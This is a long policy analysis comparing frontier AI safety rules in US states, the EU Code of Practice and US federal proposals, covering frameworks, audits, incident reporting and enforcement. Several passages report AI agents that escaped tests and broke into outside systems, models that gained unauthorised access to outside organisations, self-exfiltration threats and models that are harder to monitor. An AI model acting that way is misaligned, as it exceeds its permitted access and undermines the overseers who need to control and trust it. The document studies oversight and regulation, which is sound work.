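Illinois's law and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous reporting channel for employees, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly reports to the company's officers and directors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, wrongly presents the Illinois channel as an improvement on California's protections; the audit is a much more important difference between the two laws.

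The auditor must be competent and have experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls.

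Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The act gives them no clear right to the full version. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with financial audits, so an auditor that wants the job again next year has a reason to be lenient.

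The laws reach well beyond the three states. New York's applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in one of the three states, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world. The firm reports that only a handful of models now exceed the computing threshold, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers under New York's law.

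### The incentive to promise vaguely

A law that enforces a company's own promises can punish the company that promised the most. Suppose one developer's framework commits it to halt training if a model succeeds at a weapons-related task in more than 5% of attempts, while a rival's promises only "appropriate safeguards in light of all the evidence". Both models succeed in 10% of attempts, and both companies continue training. The first company has broken its framework and can be sued, but the second has probably done nothing unlawful, even though its model is just as dangerous and its framework gave the public less information.

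A careful lawyer would therefore advise the first company to write its framework more like the second's. The law also lets a developer that expects to reach a threshold rewrite its framework, publish the change with a justification within 30 days, and then comply with the new version. No state official has to accept the justification, though it may embarrass the company.

Legislators have mainly addressed this problem by listing what a framework must contain. The California and New York statutes both include a finding that, under voluntary publication, not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently. A developer can no longer leave out awkward topics such as internal use or the security of its weights, but it can still address all ten required topics in general terms. New York's requirement of detail does more to prevent such vagueness, especially if the state's new office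 uses its power to make rules.

Publicity should help too. Each new model comes with a summary of the developer's risk assessments, which researchers and journalists can compare with the framework and with rivals' reports. A company with an evasive framework may lose customers or invite stricter legislation. But these pressures existed before the laws, and they work best on companies that care about their reputation for safety.

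Audits offer a stronger check on compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. An Illinois auditor will be able to discover, for example, that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run. However, the auditor checks compliance with the statute and the framework, and the act doesn't require an assessment of whether the thresholds are low enough or the safeguards strong enough. Audits may also encourage developers to make vague promises, because an auditor can more easily identify a breach of a precise one.

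In the best-known complaint so far, the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that OpenAI had treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model at that level, and that OpenAI had released this one without them.

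OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that combine High cybersecurity capability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods. Its tests had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this.

OpenAI wrote the sentence, decided what it meant after the release, and ran the tests that supported its interpretation, though that interpretation may well be what it originally meant. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, although it directs courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. Only the attorney general can take the question to court, and no lawsuit over the release appears to have followed. Until a court rules on such a case, developers have little reason to expect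 that ambiguity will count against them.

### Separate documents for the law

Developers have also responded by separating their legally enforceable frameworks from their voluntary policies. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It sets out tiers for assessing a model's abilities in these areas and describes how Anthropic approaches safeguards, secures model weights and handles incidents. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice, which can go beyond the law or differ from it.

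OpenAI published its compliance framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026, three months after the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. OpenAI based it on the Preparedness Framework, so the company's two documents are more closely tied than Anthropic's.

A developer that relied on the Preparedness Framework alone might not fully comply with the state laws. The framework addresses far larger disasters than the laws do, and it sets no capability thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons, which the laws expressly include. A second document can fill these gaps without forcing the company to redesign its internal policy around a statute.

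Separation also protects ambitious promises, because if every sentence of a voluntary policy could lead to a penalty, companies would have a reason to delete their most demanding commitments or never make them. But the public may then hear about a stricter promise than the one the attorney general can enforce.

Courts may not accept the separation between a developer's voluntary policy and its legally required framework. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and many voluntary policies fit that description. A developer would answer that it has designated another document to meet its legal duty. Even if a court agreed, the law's ban on misleading statements covers how a company manages catastrophic risk in general, so a developer that publicly claimed to follow its voluntary policy while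 ignoring it could still face a penalty.

### Auditors and certifiers

Other states have considered outside checks. CSIS found that Michigan's H.B. 4668 would require third-party evaluations but was not close to passing, while a Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, would leave them optional. Connecticut has adopted a narrower law focused on whistleblower protection and internal channels for reporting risk, according to a summary of a post by Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

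As introduced by state senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, California's SB 813 would have the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would be voluntary, but it would help developers defend themselves if someone sued over an injury or property damage.

Unlike Illinois's auditors, who check whether a company kept its promises, these certifiers would apply standards of their own, so a developer could not pass simply by promising little. In this respect SB 813 resembles Braithwaite's proposal that someone outside the firm should approve its rules, except that private organisations would do most of the reviewing.

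A legal defence is also valuable to developers, and if certifiers granted it too easily, injured people would bear part of the losses. Several certifiers might compete for the same few developers, who could then choose the most lenient. Much would depend on how strictly the attorney general approved certifiers and whether the state had the expertise to notice when one lowered its standards.

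## How the European Union sets the contents of company frameworks

The European Union also has developers write their own frameworks, but it specifies the contents in much more detail than the American states do. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes broad duties on the developers of the most advanced models. The Code of Practice explains how to meet them. Each developer that signs the code writes a framework that follows it and sends the framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

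### From the Act to the framework

The Act's strictest duties for model developers concern "systemic risk". This is a risk that is specific to models at least as capable as the most advanced ones and that significantly affects the EU market, for instance through large-scale harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 55 requires developers of such models to evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models from theft and attack, and report serious incidents. It does not specify how thoroughly they must do any of this.

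*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into the ten commitments of its Safety and Security chapter. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote it, and developers took part in the drafting alongside academics and civil society groups. The first commitment is to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework. A signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework. The signatory has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

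Developers that don't sign the Code must show that they comply with the Act "through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The AI Office may also use the Code to judge companies that reject it. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents general-purpose AI developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects developers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way".

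### What a framework must contain

Every signatory must address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, such as distorting the beliefs of large populations through personalised persuasion. It must also look for other systemic risks and write scenarios showing how each one might lead to harm.

A signatory can't omit any of the four risks on the grounds that it is hard to measure. OpenAI has signed the Code, so its submission to the AI Office must cover persuasion and nuclear and radiological weapons, even though its Preparedness Framework sets no thresholds for them.

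For each of the four risks, the framework must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the developer's current model has not reached. The framework must also explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable, outline the safeguards needed at each tier, and estimate when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

When a signatory compares a model with these tiers, it must leave a safety margin for tests that failed to draw out the model's full abilities, improvements after testing, and safeguards that users or the model might get around. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict the model or take it off the market.

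The Code is more specific about protecting model weights. Developers must design their security to withstand a range of attackers, including a team of about ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They must also protect against insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The Code lists measures such as 256-bit encryption, but developers can substitute others that achieve the same objective.

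The duty to protect a model's weights does not apply if someone has released a more capable model for anyone to download, presumably because a thief would gain little. Unlike OpenAI's framework, the Code has no general clause that lets a developer adjust its safeguards in response to a rival.

The developer must also send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. In the report, the developer explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable developments would undermine that conclusion. The report also includes test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder for the developer to show only flattering examples. A company acting in good faith can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version. The Code doesn't require the AI Office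 to approve the framework or the report before release, a step that was central to Braithwaite's proposal.

### How much each company still decides

Signatories must set risk tiers, but they still have a lot of freedom in how they define them. Suppose two signatories are writing their next tier for biological weapons. One defines it as a model that can help people with basic training make a known pathogen, and the other as a model that can help experts design a new one. If each then builds a model that can do the first but not the second, only the first signatory's model has reached its next tier.

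The first company has reached its tier, so it must have the corresponding safeguards in place before it proceeds. The second has not reached its tier and may be able to release its model with its existing safeguards. Both have measurable tiers, including at least one that they have not reached, as well as a written justification and a safety margin. They may also estimate the remaining risk in different ways, since the Code allows either a word such as "moderate" or a percentage.

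The AI Office could object that the second company's tier is not "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, judged by best practice or something better. But the Code defines best practice as whatever developers of these models accept as the best available method. The second company will therefore struggle to defend its tier if most developers adopt the first company's, but the AI Office will have a weaker case if most are lenient. A developer that adopts a strict tier early can raise the standard for its rivals, while a group of reluctant developers can keep it low.

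The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out key performance indicators, which might have reduced this freedom by measuring every company in the same way, and relied on stronger reporting commitments instead. The final chapter has common procedures and headings, but no common score at which a model becomes too dangerous.

### Outside evaluation and its exceptions

The Code makes outside testing the default, whereas OpenAI's framework leaves it to the company's discretion. Besides running their own tests, signatories must have qualified evaluators examine a model's systemic risks. These evaluators can't depend on the developer financially or let it direct their conclusions. They should get adequate access to the model, including a version with few safeguards where appropriate. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations.

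Under one of two exceptions, a developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must know of no other reason to expect greater danger. This spares companies from repeating outside evaluation for every small release. However, the reference model need not have had an outside evaluation, and it can be a model that went on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025.

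The other exception covers a developer that searches early but can't find a qualified evaluator. A public call lasting 20 business days is one acceptable way to search. A developer that uses this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in its report to the AI Office why it had no outside evaluator. Few organisations have the expertise for this work, so the exception may be needed. But the developer runs the search and judges the candidates itself, so it has some room to conclude that nobody is qualified.

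After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market and to the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

These evaluators test the model, whereas an Illinois auditor will check whether the developer followed its framework. The Code leaves that check largely to the developer. At least once a year, the developer must assess whether its framework is still adequate and list any times it failed to follow the framework. It must do this sooner if a serious incident or a change in its models casts doubt on the framework. If it updates the framework, it must record what changed and why.

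### Incident reports

The Code requires an initial report within:

- two days if a model contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights

The reporting period starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion of involvement is enough to require a report. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

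Unlike California's law, the Code requires a report on the theft of model weights even if nobody is hurt. It also expressly covers cyberattacks, so its wording fits the break-in at Hugging Face much better than the California law's does.

### Who signed and who refused

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice had about 26 initial signatories in August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the list of companies that had signed the whole Code was down to 21, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, NVIDIA and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list.

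The number of signatories is a weak indicator of safety, because the Code's safety chapter applies only to the few developers whose models carry systemic risk. Mistral had not published the framework it promised at Seoul, but the Code requires it to have one and give it to the AI Office if it develops a model with systemic risk.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. He argued that it created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act, but he didn't name them. xAI announced that month that it would sign only the safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code were deeply harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. Its objections didn't cover the safety chapter, so they don't support Meta's case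 against that chapter.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models and require developers to reduce risks. In extreme cases it can "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

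On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. By October the Commission had sent more than 30 requests, on subjects including copyright and cybersecurity. That month Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients. Anthropic had disclosed that its models, too, had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests.

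In November, Virkkunen said the August requests had gone to all the main developers, who had replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The AI Office was still analysing their answers when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions on 6 November, this time specifically about the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission's action as an investigation of the two companies, but Virkkunen's account suggests something more preliminary.

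The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said a formal investigation was a possible next step, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have found a breach or imposed a fine so far.

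If it tries, it may first have to prove that the Act applies. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Some legal experts therefore think the Act doesn't cover the summer's incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

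OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, whose commitments on risk assessment and incident reports cover a model's whole life, including development before release. This puts them in a weaker position to object than a company that never signed. But the Code is voluntary, and a fine would still have to be based on the Act.

### Whether the Code goes beyond the Act

Meta's complaint has some basis in the text. Article 55 of the Act requires developers to test their models against deliberate attacks but doesn't specify who must do this, and explanatory recital 114 mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". The Code adds the requirement to use outside testers, with two exceptions, although Virkkunen describes outside testing as an obligation under the Act for very capable models. The Act's definition of a serious incident, as adopted in 2024, also doesn't list cybersecurity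 breaches separately, whereas the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting them.

Duties as broad as those in Article 55 mean little until someone says what an adequate evaluation involves. If the Code doesn't say, each developer will decide for itself whether its own tests were good enough. This is a better defence of the Code than the usual one, that nobody has to sign it, which is less convincing if the AI Office judges everyone against the Code's contents, as Mätzler's account implies.

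Supporters of stricter enforcement want to avoid that situation. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about test results and computing power. Virkkunen's admission about learning of incidents from the press supports their argument, since even companies that do report may give the regulator an incomplete account.

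The AI Office can't easily do all this checking itself. It has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks that is far too few for the risks. The EU also waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export control orders. Independent evaluators can make up for some of this, but a developer that chooses its own evaluator still influences who examines its work.

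Meta's objection to how the EU introduced the requirement is therefore reasonable, because the EU put it in a voluntary code instead of the Act itself. Its objection to outside evaluation is weaker, because a company under pressure to release a model is poorly placed to be the only judge of its safety. The EU could answer the first objection by writing the requirement into the Act, which would also bind developers that have refused to sign the code.

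## What national governments say they want

National governments disagree about who should write the safety rules for frontier AI, and the American government is itself divided. President Trump wants developers to regulate themselves. The main bill in the House of Representatives would require each large developer to write a framework and have a licensed outside body judge it, while two senators want the government to test the models. Britain asked companies for their safety policies in 2023 and later spoke of legislation, but it has not produced a bill. South Korea has a binding law with small fines, and Japan relies on guidance. China sets its own tests, but they mostly cover what chatbots may say.

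### Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects government systems, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

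The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered, give officials access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it before the public does. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to those partners. The order sets no minimum, so a developer that offered two days would still be taking part.

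The order doesn't ask developers to write safety frameworks or give existing ones any role in this scheme. The threshold for a covered model depends only on cyberattack capability, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model. The order also bars agencies from using this scheme to create a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing models, though Congress could still pass a licensing law.

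Trump had turned down a stricter version of the order. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*, an earlier draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review before release and formal government authority to evaluate frontier models. On 21 May he cancelled the signing because he feared the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". Some officials in his administration were apparently ready for mandatory review.

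The scheme's secrecy has also drawn criticism. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that officials keep their tests classified but publish a simple screening criterion, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face review. Export controls on computer hardware already use public measures such as processor speed. This seems a reasonable compromise, since developers could train a model to do well on a published test but would struggle to game a measure of the computation they used.

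The order is tougher on criminals than on developers. It tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. But American hacking law mostly punishes intentional access, so the instruction suits cases against people who deliberately use AI to break in better than cases against a developer whose agents escaped from a test.

### Testing by agreement

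The federal government also tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration created it by restructuring the AI Safety Institute it had inherited. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes this as part of a shift in federal attention from AI safety to AI security.

CAISI works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, says CAISI reports more than 40 evaluations of frontier models. AI CERTs also says testers have worked with unreleased models in classified and unclassified settings, though some developers won't share their model weights. The count is little evidence of how thorough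 the tests were or whether any of them changed a company's plans.

These agreements are the closest thing the United States now has to government evaluation, but they depend on the developer's consent. They also fit poorly with the executive order, which gives the NSA the decision on covered models and the Commerce Department only a consulting role. A developer could therefore be dealing with two sets of federal testers, neither of which can stop a release.

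### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, Trump and six technology executives signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The White House also calls the agreement the Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

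The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the document at length. Each company agrees to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
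- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and outside assessors and sees that the company fixes what they find

The four layers go further than the 2023 White House commitments in one respect, by requiring each company to bring in an outside auditor to look at its controls. But they don't require companies to publish anything, while the 2023 commitments included publishing reports on safety tests. The four layers also set no capability thresholds and don't say when a company must stop training or withhold a model.

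The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose one company's monitor is set to flag every attempt by a model to reach the internet during a test, and another's is set to flag only successful break-ins. If both monitors work, both companies pass, although the second would learn of trouble much later. Illinois's audits have a similar weakness because they check a developer against its own framework, but the developer must at least publish that framework and a summary of the audit.

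The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could eventually replace each company's private choices with common ones. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

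The agreement came with no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing". He also said the developers should be left in charge because the models are complex and it is hard to have outsiders "get into" them. This is an odd argument for an agreement that requires each company to hire outsiders to do that. The argument is also weaker for CAISI, whose testers already examine unreleased models.

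The companies were less definite than the president about the future. The document says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start".

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson, and senior officials from the Department of War and the government's personnel office.

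Members of the task force met the companies on 3 December, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates they agreed. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies make a weaker commitment on their board committees, which they "will aim" to have meet by the same day.

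In its first two months, the agreement produced a timetable but no published audit. Outsiders can use the dates to check progress, such as whether a company has named an auditor by the end of the year. They should learn more from the minimum standards, if they can read them.

Enforcement agencies apply existing law whatever the president prefers. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. Crowell & Moring nevertheless describe the commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and state attorneys general as increasingly aggressive in investigating alleged harms from AI. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so it might bring a case against a company that publicly and falsely claimed to follow the agreement, although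 its chairman now also helps lead the president's task force.

### Whether voluntary rules become binding

Liu, writing before the Joint Commitment, compares the June executive order with two earlier attempts to start with voluntary rules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework in 2014. A 2017 presidential order gave federal agencies 90 days to report how they were implementing it, and the White House budget office could flag or cut the technology budgets of agencies that did badly. The framework spread to government contractors, and states including Ohio and Utah gave companies that followed it, or similar standards, a defence against data-breach lawsuits.

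The Obama administration had less success with its Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which it announced in 2012 as a voluntary code while saying from the start that it wanted a law. It published a draft bill in 2015, but industry called the draft excessive, consumer groups objected to its loopholes and its preemption of stronger state laws, and no member of Congress sponsored it.

Liu's explanation is that the government controlled its own agencies' budgets but had no similar leverage over companies like Facebook. She thinks AI is closer to the cybersecurity case because developers want federal contracts and the reputation that comes with them.

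That is plausible for the models the government buys. It is less convincing for the dangers that arose in the summer of 2026, when agents escaped during tests unrelated to any federal sale. A contract could require company-wide controls, but the vendor could give it up if those controls cost more than the contract was worth. According to Liu, the Cybersecurity Framework is still voluntary for most private operators of critical infrastructure more than a decade after its publication.

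### Company frameworks in the House bills

On 4 June 2026, two days after the executive order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft contains several strict requirements for companies. The White House has been sceptical of such approaches, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

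The draft's core requirement was that companies publish a framework. According to Broadband Breakfast, developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to explain how they identify and manage catastrophic risks, which the draft defined much as California does. Licensed independent auditors with full access to each company's records, staff and systems would check every six months whether it was following its framework. A company that failed to comply could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

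Unlike the state laws, the draft sets penalties by the day, so a 30-day violation could cost up to $30 million. California's law leaves open whether a month-long failure is one violation or many.

CAISI would oversee the system. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* puts its proposed funding at $100 million a year for three years. The draft would also establish CAISI in law, so a future president could not abolish it alone.

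In return, states would lose, for three years, the power to regulate how developers build AI models. They could still regulate how people use AI, and their general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights would stand. The federal transparency and audit duties would expire after the same three years unless Congress renewed them.

The administration had already tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Commerce Department to withhold some funding under a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected.

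People who wanted federal rules disagreed about whether those rules should preempt state laws. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would leave America behind China. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that states had been a backstop while Congress stalled, and called it "a generational mistake" to restrict them.

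History largely supports Carson's point about Congress. But the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are already alike in most respects, so state rules differ less than Houchin suggests, and the draft's audits would be more frequent than any state's. For frontier safety, the exchange might leave the public better protected for three years. The bigger loss would be the states' freedom to respond to a danger that the federal bill's drafters had not foreseen.

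### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The frontier provisions became the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Obernolte describes the bill's purpose as "requiring transparency, independent evaluation, and timely reporting of serious safety incidents" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

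The FRONTIER Act would still make the company framework the core duty, but it would give outside reviewers a more demanding job than Illinois's auditors have. Licensed verification organisations would assess whether each very large developer's framework, if properly followed, is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this to writing detailed technical standards into law because the rules can change as models and good practice change.

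Of these proposals, this one comes closest to Braithwaite's scheme of company rules with outside approval. A developer could no longer protect itself by promising "appropriate safeguards", because a verifier could find that too vague to be adequate. The verifiers would also take over the hardest judgement, how much risk is tolerable, and would have to make it using the same immature tests that developers use. If developers can choose their verifier, they may pick a lenient one, which is also a risk under California's SB 813.

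The bill also seems to let the commerce secretary suspend or limit models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a page from a legislation tracker. Neither the executive order nor the Joint Commitment gives any official such a power.

The bill's effect on state law is contentious here too. The sponsors present the bill as a single national standard. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The office also said the bill would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another California law on watermarking AI content.

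In September, the FRONTIER Act was still waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, although eleven other bills from the package had cleared the House Science Committee in July. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the bills could be recombined for a floor vote in December. There is no sign that the House has voted, and any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

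House leaders don't seem to be in a hurry. After the September meeting at the White House, Speaker Mike Johnson said technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House report on AI and that consensus was "elusive". Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, is more hopeful. He says both the large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and third-party audits.

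### Mandatory testing and a ban

The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI regulation yet seen at the federal level. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, is stricter in at least one way. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and developers above a set level of computing power would have to submit their models to it before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

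Under the bill, the government would do the testing, and a company framework would be at most a supplement. Its stated purpose is to create the federal programme, with no mention of displacing state law. Developers would no longer be the only judges of their own models, but a test before release would come too late to prevent an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation.

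Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further and proposed a ban. A framework sets conditions for going ahead, so it would serve no purpose for banned work.

### Britain and East Asia

In 2023 Britain asked companies for their policies but did not require them. The government elected in 2024 said in that July's King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation, that it would seek to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". It has not introduced a bill, and its AI update of September 2026 listed none for frontier models. In the meantime the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers, much as CAISI does. After more than two years, this voluntary approach is better evidence of Britain's policy than the government's stated preference for binding rules.

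South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computation to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They must also set up a system for handling safety incidents and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The implementing decree sets the computation threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as California's law, and adds other conditions.

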